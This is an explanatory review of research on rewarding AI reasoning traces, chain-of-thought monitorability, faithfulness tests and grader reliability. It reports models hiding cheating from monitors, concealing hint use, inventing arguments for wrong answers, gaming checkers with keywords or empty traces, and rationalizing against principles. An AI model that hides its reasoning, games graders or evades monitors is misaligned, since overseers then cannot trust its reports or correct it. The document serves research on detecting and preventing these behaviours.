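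DeepSeek did part of this with R1, whose helpfulness grader saw only the final summary. Baker and colleagues mention the related option of supervising only part of the trace but leave it to future research. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarize or clean up the trace for users who want to see the model's reasoning, so the original doesn't have to be fit for publication.

The compromise gives the customer reasons that pass checks, but they may not be the reasons behind the model's decision. A model that pays every small claim could still write a letter that passes every check. An auditor can look for such differences by comparing the letter with the private trace. This works only if the comparison doesn't affect the reward, because a model penalized for mismatches could earn the reward by changing the trace to fit the letter.

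Hiding the trace from graders doesn't fully protect it, because the same parameters produce the trace and the final response. Training the response to sound careful and harmless can change the trace in the same direction, an effect called spillover. Guan and colleagues note that earlier research has observed it. Korbak and colleagues describe an even less direct route, in which people see the trace while rating responses and their ratings train a reward model. The reward model then passes on their preferences without receiving the trace as input.

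Spillover may matter more than the accidents did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into traces than OpenAI's do, mainly because Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between private reasoning and output. Fine-tuning on examples from an earlier model with uninformative traces can have a similar effect, as can methods such as deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules. The review of OpenAI's disclosure concludes that outside critics should not focus too much on whether graders see traces.

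Scoring the justification adds to this pressure because it rewards the model for writing respectable reasons a few lines below its private ones. This is still likely to do less harm than scoring the trace directly, and the tests OpenAI used after its accident could help measure how much less.

### The case for training the reasons directly

People who favor scoring the reasoning trace argue that outcome rewards can make a model behave well without controlling why. A model that behaves well for bad reasons may stop doing so when circumstances change. The trace is the only place a developer can read something like the model's reasons and reinforce the good ones. If the model really uses its trace to reach decisions, changing how it reasons there should change how it decides.

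Korbak and colleagues think it is plausible, "though far from clear", that some kinds of process supervision could substantially improve a model's alignment, and they warn that an unconditional commitment to preserving reasoning traces could rule these out. They write that developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if such training brought a dramatic improvement in alignment. They advise developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them in decisions about training and release. A developer that sees monitorability decline might, for example, go back to an earlier version of the model.

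*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal developed partly at the company AE Studio, tries to avoid the trade altogether. It works in four stages:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer.
2. An answer check fixes the total reward.
3. Reviewer models read the trace and identify the steps that helped to solve the problem.
4. Training assigns the reward to those steps and gives the others nothing.

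Suppose a response to the cafeteria problem restates the question, computes 23 − 20 = 3 and then computes 3 + 6 = 9. The reviewers, who see only the text, might split a reward of 1 between the two calculations. If the text reflects how the model solved the problem, the credit goes to the steps that produced the answer and the model learns faster than it would if some of the credit were wasted on other steps. The author expects this difference to favour faithful reasoning over time, even though nothing rewards faithfulness directly.

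The proposal tries to prevent gaming by letting reviewers decide only where the reward goes, not how large it is. That removes one incentive, but training still makes any credited step more likely. If reviewers tend to credit tidy explanations that contributed nothing to the decision, the model will produce more of them even if the total reward never changes. The total may also change, because the simplest version rewards every token in a useful step, so longer steps would receive more reward unless the developer divides a fixed amount among the tokens.

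The author acknowledges other ways the method could fail. A model whose traces are unfaithful from the start would get misplaced credit, and reviewers may disagree about less structured tasks. If faithful reasoning doesn't improve performance, the method would create no pressure towards it. The proposal came with a plan for experiments but no results.

### Rewarding traces for being informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do have results for a reward on traces, though it involves no judgment of whether the reasoning is good. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. If oᵢ is the output that followed trace zᵢ, the trace's reward is

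rᵢ = [log P(oᵢ given zᵢ) − log(average of P(oᵢ given z) over all the traces)] / length of oᵢ

Suppose there are two traces and the output is the single word "pay". The model gives this word a probability of 0.9 after the trace that led to it and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the model gives "pay" the same probability after either trace, the reward is 0. The reward therefore favours traces that distinguish this output from others the model might have produced. Training also concentrates on the least informative traces, and a penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace, so that it can't easily give its words new private meanings.

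One test used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to hide its cheating through earlier training against a monitor. The new training raised the share of the model's hacks that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding length alone produced traces about as long but raised detection to just 3.9%. In another test, training for brevity had made a 120-billion-parameter model's traces less complete and harder to follow. The method recovered 56% of the lost quality on the science questions closest to its training data, 42% on a broad knowledge test and 24% on AIME, and kept most of the savings in length.

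The repairs were partial, and most of the hidden cheating stayed hidden. But the results show that rewarding the trace doesn't have to make it less informative, because the effect depends on what the reward favours. This reward never uses a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. It also doesn't encourage valid steps, since a trace full of false statements can predict its output perfectly.

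### Monitorability in late 2026

Traces may be losing their value as evidence even where nobody scores them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at controlling their traces, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide things in them. By November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) were less optimistic in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. They also found that models can solve more problems without writing any steps when the base model predicts text better, or after some changes in architecture. Control over traces and the ability to solve problems without them are both imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the researchers conclude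 that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, is harder to monitor than earlier models, according to its system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. That would weaken the argument that long reasoning has to appear in the chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a wider trend from tests of unreleased models, with several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable weakening.

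In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his co-authors asked developers in a 2025 paper to report monitorability, and that Pachocki has warned against a race towards models that can't be monitored. Under a European Union code of practice, developers now file this information with the AI Office. draganover writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring traces. If they do, the main drawback of scoring the trace will shrink, because the trace will contain less evidence to protect.

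## Does the written reasoning produce the decision?

Scoring a trace improves a decision only if the decision depends on the trace. If a model chooses an answer first and then writes reasons to fit it, a step score may improve the reasons without changing the answer. The insurer's model that pays every claim under $1,000 could learn to cite both policy conditions perfectly on valid claims and still pay a small claim filed on day 40.

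The five positions differ in how much they require the written reasoning to produce the decision. Step scores and support checks require this most, because they influence the decision through the trace. The theorem in favour of outcome rewards requires only a correlation between sound traces and right answers, which could exist even if the traces had no effect on the answers. People who monitor traces need them to reveal what drove a decision, whether or not the text caused it. A formal proof justifies its conclusion however the model reached it, but if the proof played no part in the decision, the model's next decision may have no valid proof.

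Reading a trace can't settle the matter, so researchers change something and watch the result.

| Test | What researchers do | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Add a note to the prompt that suggests an answer | The model adopts the answer without mentioning the note |
| Paired questions | Ask a question and its reverse | The model gives the same answer to both and argues for it differently |
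| Truncation | Cut the trace short and make the model answer | The answer is the same as with the full trace |
| Alteration | Put an error into one step and have the model continue | The answer doesn't change |

Tests that use hints or paired questions check for influences that the trace leaves out, while tests that truncate or alter the trace measure whether the answer depends on it. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For example, a hint might lead the model to look for arguments for option C, and those arguments might then produce the answer, even though the trace never mentions the hint.

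### Planted hints

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with added hints. They attributed the answer to a Stanford professor in one hint, placed it in fake metadata in another, and in another told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system. They confirmed that the models were using the hints, then counted how often the models mentioned them in their written reasoning.

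| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 25% | 39% |
| Unauthorized access | 41% | 19% |

Traces that didn't mention the hint were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. When the hint was correct, a model could write a valid argument for the right answer and pass every check on the answer, the steps and the support, even though the hint had determined its answer.

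Anthropic expected outcome rewards on harder problems to help, because a model that relies more on its trace might also disclose more in it. It trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming. The rate at which the model mentioned the hints rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 41% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

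In another experiment, the company rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the test settings it admitted using the hints less than 2% of the time. It often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. A grader that checks each step has a good chance of catching such an argument, because it must contain an error somewhere, but the grader has much less to catch when the hint is correct.

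### Paired questions

Few real prompts contain hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden influences in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that compare two things in both orders, so the correct answer to one question in each pair is Yes and the other is No.

One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered No, as it did in 198 of 200 attempts. With the places swapped, it incorrectly answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but the model could not have reached both by applying the same rule.

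The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, the model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
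| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

Reasoning models did much better, but more reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when it could use 64,000 thinking tokens instead of 1,024. It made up reasons for answers to some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

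The 0.04% for Claude is compatible with the 25% from the hint study, which counted only responses in which a hint had changed the answer. The 0.04% is a share of all pairs, and the test behind it detects only one influence, a bias towards Yes or No. A model without that bias would score close to zero even if its written reasoning had no effect on its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

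Another, more innocent explanation is that the order of the words changes which facts the model recalls. But the models sometimes kept their facts fixed for one question and changed them for its reverse, which let them give the same answer to both. The researchers could also partly detect the lean in the model's internal activity before the trace began. They call this evidence preliminary.

### Cutting traces short and altering them

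*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early truncation test, which cuts the trace after each sentence and has the model answer immediately. If the answer has stopped changing, the remaining reasoning is probably post hoc, meaning the model wrote it after reaching its conclusion. Post hoc reasoning can still be an accurate account of how the model reached that conclusion. A model may also finish a calculation halfway through and spend the rest of the trace checking it, so an unchanged answer near the end proves little.

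Altering a step gives clearer evidence in one direction, because if the model takes up the error and gets the answer wrong, the answer must depend on the text. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. The table shows how often the error carried through to a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

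| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama mostly ignored the error on easy tasks and followed it far more often on hard ones. The type of error explains little of this difference. Changing a number misled Gemma 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on harder multi-step arithmetic. Within MMLU, where every question has four options, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a set of questions on global facts.

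The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people labelled a random sample and found that errors carried through in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

The third model, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, followed planted errors much less often. It may still have used its traces. A model that notices an error, writes a correction and continues from there is using its trace, even though its answer doesn't change. The test can't always distinguish this from ignoring the text. The share of Gemma's correct continuations classed as silently ignoring the error varied greatly with the judge's instructions, while the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

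Other studies suggest that reasoning models often correct errors in their written reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters and Wikipedia passages into the reasoning traces of nine such models. The models nearly always recovered, often by writing something like "Wait" and returning to the problem. Every model could already solve all of the problems, which made recovery more likely.

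Paraphrasing the reasoning while keeping its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to under 8%, and early paraphrasing shortened many traces by around 60%. Adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated passage early in a logic problem raised the rate of recovery by about 20 points. In these models, the answer depends on the trace, including its style. Rewarding tidy, confident reasoning could therefore make decisions worse by training models to express less doubt.

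A model's size also affects how much it relies on written steps. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the opening steps of GSM8K solutions, some of them corrupted. A false calculation reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, and large models' accuracy by far less. Adding irrelevant remarks reduced accuracy by at most 6%. The small models lost much more than Gemma, which lost 3.9% on the same benchmark, perhaps because Gemma was continuing its own trace on a question it had already answered correctly. Still, both results fit the idea that a model relies on written steps when it would struggle to do the work without them.

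### What outcome rewards do to the trace

These experiments test models after training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to track models during RLVR.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) turns truncation into a score. For a trace of T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer after reading the question and only the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after the whole trace. Then

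CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are:

JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − (H(p) + H(r))/2, where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 (the two probabilities are equal) to 1 (one is 0% and the other is 100%). Suppose a four-token trace ends with a 90% chance of the answer 9. If the chance was 90% after the first token and stayed there, CIR is 0. If the chance was 10% after each of the first two tokens and 90% after each of the last two, the divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0 and 0, and CIR is about 0.27.

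The score also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. On a pay-or-deny decision, a model that gives each answer a 50% probability until the last token, then gives one answer 100%, scores at most 0.31. This makes it hard to compare scores from tasks with different numbers of possible answers.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) asks whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. A program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the trace. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the remaining text twice, once with the question in view and once without it:

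SR = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 if they don't

If a trace gives 23 − 20 = 3 and then adds 6, the reader can reach 9 with or without the question, but a trace that only contains a plan to "work through the numbers in order" is useless without it. SR resembles the support checks behind consistency bonuses, but hiding the question prevents the reader from solving the problem independently and crediting the trace.

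Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and an outcome reward on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and operations on grids of numbers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer on those tasks was largely fixed before it wrote the trace. Scores that started low rarely rose during training.

Some traces no longer contained any reasoning. For futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, one example trace consisted only of a sentence saying that the player needs to solve the puzzle. A Llama model trained on the same task copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions.

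To test whether such traces contributed anything, the researchers trained another copy of the model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model with traces was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one without. On tasks where either measure was high, the model with traces did 18 points better. This strongly supports the measures, since it shows independently that the low-scoring traces weren't helping.

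CIR held steady or rose on 21 of the 40 tasks, so the results don't show that outcome rewards generally damage traces. CIR and SR both rose reliably where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. An outcome reward seems to strengthen the trace when the model needs the trace to earn the reward, but nothing prevents the trace from deteriorating when the model can earn the reward another way.

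### Training a model to use its reasoning

The traces may have been empty because the model couldn't reliably write the reasoning these tasks need. To test this, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write worked explanations, as if for a student. They fine-tuned the model on 2 to 512 of these explanations, leaving out the final answers, then ran RLVR as before. The figures are approximate.

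| Expert traces | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. These results support the view that the model had lacked suitable reasoning to build on, and they suggest that its empty traces had lowered its accuracy. With only an outcome reward, the model had found a shortcut that worked some of the time and had stopped improving. But the expert traces also taught it something about how to do the tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of relying on a trace.

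The second remedy needs no expert. The researchers added one of the measures to the outcome reward:

R = outcome + α · SR, or R = outcome + β · CIR

Estimating CIR at only ten points in the trace saved computation. A weight of 1 worked best for both rewards. Each reward generally raised both measures, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three repeat runs with a slightly smaller CIR weight confirmed this, although progress was faster at first with the outcome reward alone. Neither reward improved accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero, because neither carries information about how to solve them.

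If the scores are added with a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a self-contained trace gets the same reward as a right answer with a vague one. A model can also cheat on SR by copying the question into its trace, so that hiding the question makes no difference. Yu and colleagues wrote a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. The models trained with the added rewards improved on this version too, so copying doesn't explain the gains.

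Neither measure checks whether the steps are valid. Insurance response D, which denies the claim because of an invented 14-day limit, could score well on both. After training with the SR reward, the model wrote in one trace that each of two patterns would take ten swaps and then concluded that the minimum was −1 because the two numbers were equal.

In a subtler case from the MATH experiment, a problem asks for the area of the region between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, a square with an area of 4.5. In the sample trace from the end of training, the model describes a triangle with two corners outside the region and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The working leads to the right answer, but the geometry is wrong. Rewarding the answer's dependence on the trace makes the trace worth scoring, but a separate check still has to score its validity.

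### Tasks too hard to do without a trace

Defenders of traces reply that these failures mostly come from tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, whereas a hard enough problem requires it to reason in the text. Anthropic concedes that the questions in its hint study didn't require a trace.

Much of the evidence suggests that written reasoning affects the decision more on hard tasks. Gemma and Llama followed planted errors most often on hard tasks, and RLVR improved both of Yu and colleagues' measures on difficult mathematics. Anthropic's models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which seems to be an exception, but a model that gets the answer from a hint no longer needs to work it out.

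One limit of this reply is that a trace can be necessary without being complete. A model may need to write out a long calculation but omit why it chose one assumption over another. This omission matters less for rewarding steps, because correcting the calculation will still change the answer. But it may be the important part for someone who wants to know why the model made its decision.

The other limit is that what counts as "too hard" to do without written reasoning depends on the model, and by late 2026 models could do much harder tasks without it. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) finds that GPT-6 Astra resolves elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without a trace. Its rough estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8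 minutes to an hour. The estimate is uncertain because Astra was close to the limit of what the tests could measure. The same researchers had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra's figure for mathematics at 30 minutes.

There is little direct evidence about such models. Companies hide the raw reasoning traces of their closed models, so outside researchers can't cut them short or alter them, and most of the tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. A result from a 9-billion-parameter model on multi-step arithmetic may not hold for a model that does the same arithmetic without writing it down.

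A person can compare an insurance claim with two conditions in under a minute, so a model like Astra probably doesn't need written reasoning to make such a short decision. Scoring that reasoning would then have an uncertain effect on the decision. Before scoring the reasoning, a developer could train the model to rely on it, as the CIR reward tries to do, and check that altering the written reasons changes the decision.

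## Can the grader of the reasoning be trusted?

If a developer scores the reasoning, the result depends on how well the grader recognizes sound reasoning. A teacher who misjudges one essay in a thousand does little harm, but a model in training writes hundreds of thousands of responses, so it will probably produce some that the grader wrongly scores highly, and the reward then makes responses like them more common.

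### Random errors and errors a model can learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random grading errors from systematic ones. A random error is unrelated to the response, as when a grader reverses one verdict in ten by chance. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to produce that property, so systematic errors can become more frequent during training.

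Random errors do limited damage. Let a be the chance that the grader accepts a flawed trace and b the chance that it rejects a sound one. The gap between the average rewards of sound and flawed traces is then

J = 1 − a − b

J is the same gap as α − β in the theorem about outcome rewards, so training favours sound traces on average as long as J is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

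To study systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect answer checker and added one fault at a time.

| Fault in the checker | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers written in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stalls |
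| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

With no fault in the checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. The two keywords had different effects because models put "Certainly" in front of otherwise normal working, while "python" led them to write imitation code followed by an invented result. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome, since even very rare false acceptances could end in collapse. In the run that accepted close answers, the checker was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, which left the model little to learn from.

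### What a 5% false-acceptance rate means

Even if a grader accepts only 5% of flawed traces, its usefulness depends on how many traces are flawed. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the grader also accepts 90% of sound traces and reads 1,000 traces in total.

| Sound traces | Sound and accepted | Flawed and accepted | Flawed share of accepted traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5% |
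| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 50 | 45 | about 48 | 51% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

On questions hard enough that 95% of traces are flawed, about half of the traces the grader accepts are flawed. If all 16 responses in a GRPO group are flawed, there is a 56% chance that the grader accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that response gets an advantage of +3.87, the highest possible in a group of 16.

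If the errors are random, these large rewards go to unrelated mistakes and partly cancel out over many questions. J is 0.85, so training still favours sound traces wherever the model can write some. The errors do much more harm if the accepted 5% have something in common. Suppose the grader accepts any trace that opens with a certain phrase, and 5% of flawed traces open with it. Training reinforces the phrase each time. Once every trace opens with it, the false-acceptance rate is 100%, although the grader hasn't changed.

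### Programs that only check answers

Grading programs give conflicting results even on the easiest task, comparing a final answer with a key. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore the checker's mistake, and no person has to judge it. The audit tested four checkers, each only on the kinds of rewriting it claims to handle.

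| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's text comparison | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Three-stage check of text, number and algebra | 87.3% | Unsimplified answers that it couldn't process (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

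The last two rows are for the same software with different settings, and their verdicts differed on half of the answers. Most of these failures should be easy to fix because they come from stray characters, not difficult mathematics.

Xin also found that the three-stage checker accepts some wrong answers because it tolerates a difference of 0.01%. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one it could process when the right answer was 10,000 or more. This fault doesn't affect AIME problems because their answers don't exceed 999.

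Xin trained no models, and real responses don't contain these variations equally often, so the percentages aren't error rates for a training run. But correct answers do get rejected in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Models can often adapt to this kind of error. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

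False acceptances don't always increase during training, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a set of programming tests with unintentional gaps. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the gaps inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other tests by only 0.20, and false acceptances didn't increase over 800 steps.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

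Unless the reasoning is formal, its grader usually has to be a model, and model judges more often accept too much than too little. Gupta and Joshi report that on the same set of MATH problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. In one training run against such a judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Step scorers are open to the same kind of exploitation.

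Judges are also worse at catching errors from stronger models. One judge, working without a reference answer, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make similar mistakes. By one estimate, nine leading models together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

These figures count wrong verdicts, but a judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this for judges that choose the better of two responses. They started with comparisons that human experts had explained, and split each explanation into three to seven separate points. The judge lists five reasons of its own before its verdict. A second model then matches the two lists, using each reason at most once and giving each match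 a score from 0 to 1. If S is the highest total score that any such matching can reach and H is the number of human points, then

rationale consistency = the average of S/H over all comparisons

In one comparison, a user wanted ads of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts made four points, including that one response never named the product and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3 matched three of these points and scored 75%. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response but scored 0%. It praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

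In a test of 19 models, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar gap. The best models scored only around 40% on rationale consistency. Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but their test doesn't measure whether a model intends to deceive. A low score may also mean that the judge had good reasons the experts didn't list.

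Models that judge which of two responses is better are especially prone to reaching the right verdict through flawed reasoning, because there are only two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often chose the right response but gave a flawed critique, while right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare on mathematics problems.

### Rewarding the judge's reasons

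Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO. The reward was a score for the judge's reasons if its verdict was right, and 0 if it was wrong. The score is higher when the reasons that match the experts' points come earlier in the list. Each matching reason contributes the share of reasons up to and including it that match, and the score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of points the experts made. If the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the first two reasons had matched instead, it would be 0.5.

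The table compares this reward with one for the verdict alone, using a Qwen3 judge with 30 billion parameters. JudgeBench and RM-Bench measure how often a judge chooses the better response.

| Reward | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Rationale consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 75.7% | 84.9% | 21.1% |
| Verdict × reasons | 82.0% | 87.1% | 37.2% |

Rationale consistency was 25.1% before training, so rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, it fell to 0.05%. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the judge's verdicts stopped matching them.

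A better judge should also train better models, and Wang and colleagues tested this by using the two judges to train a chat model. The judge with the combined reward raised the model's creative-writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. On other hard prompts the score rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, which could be noise. The judge's own rationale consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3% on creative writing, which was outside the training data. The method's main drawback is that it needs people to write down their reasons.

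### When the reasoning persuades the judge

Showing a judge the reasoning can make it worse at judging the answer. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to have habits such as preferring safe options to risky ones, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. The model increasingly kept its habits and reinterpreted the principles to justify them. When told to choose the option with the highest possible payoff, one model chose a modest guaranteed reward and argued that certainty was the highest payoff.

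The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, saw the principles, the question and the reasoning. In a small number of cases it accepted an answer that clearly broke the principles, but rejected the same answer when it saw it without the reasoning. Most leading reasoning models could detect these rationalizations, so the result is mainly a warning about using a cheap model as the judge. The result also suggests having the judge rule on the answer before it reads the reasoning.

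Training against a monitor caused the sharpest loss of monitorability in OpenAI's experiments. This model gave misleading reasons without being trained that way, because its training conflicted with its instructions.

### Telling the grader what influenced the answer

Even a judge that understands the text perfectly can't tell from it whether the model used the reasons it gives. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) shows how grading can therefore reward concealment. In one test, a model answered a mathematics question with a book of solved problems in its prompt. The book included the solution, but the instructions forbade using it. A reward model penalized responses that admitted using the solution and gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention it.

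In the other test, the model fills a gap in a sentence with "his" or "her" and is instructed not to rely on stereotypes about professions. Having the reward model pick the best of 16 responses raised the share of stereotypical answers from 57% to 73%. The share of responses in which the model admitted the influence rose only from 23% to 33%.

The proposed remedy gives the reward model evidence from outside the text:

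1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. It answers again after the researchers replace the forbidden solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person".
3. If the answer changes, the forbidden information probably influenced it, so a program adds a sentence to the first response admitting this.
4. The reward model scores the response with that sentence included.

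A stricter version adds the admission only if the first answer was right or stereotypical and the second wasn't. Ferreira and colleagues used these scores for preference training, in which a model learns to favour high-scoring responses over low-scoring ones. They then counted explanations that hid a probable influence. These are the results with the larger of two reward models, counting a property as present if it appeared in most of 16 responses:

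| Training | Mathematics book | Professions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Admission after any change | 34.6% | 11.1% |
| Admission after a suspicious change | 34.3% | 15.2% |

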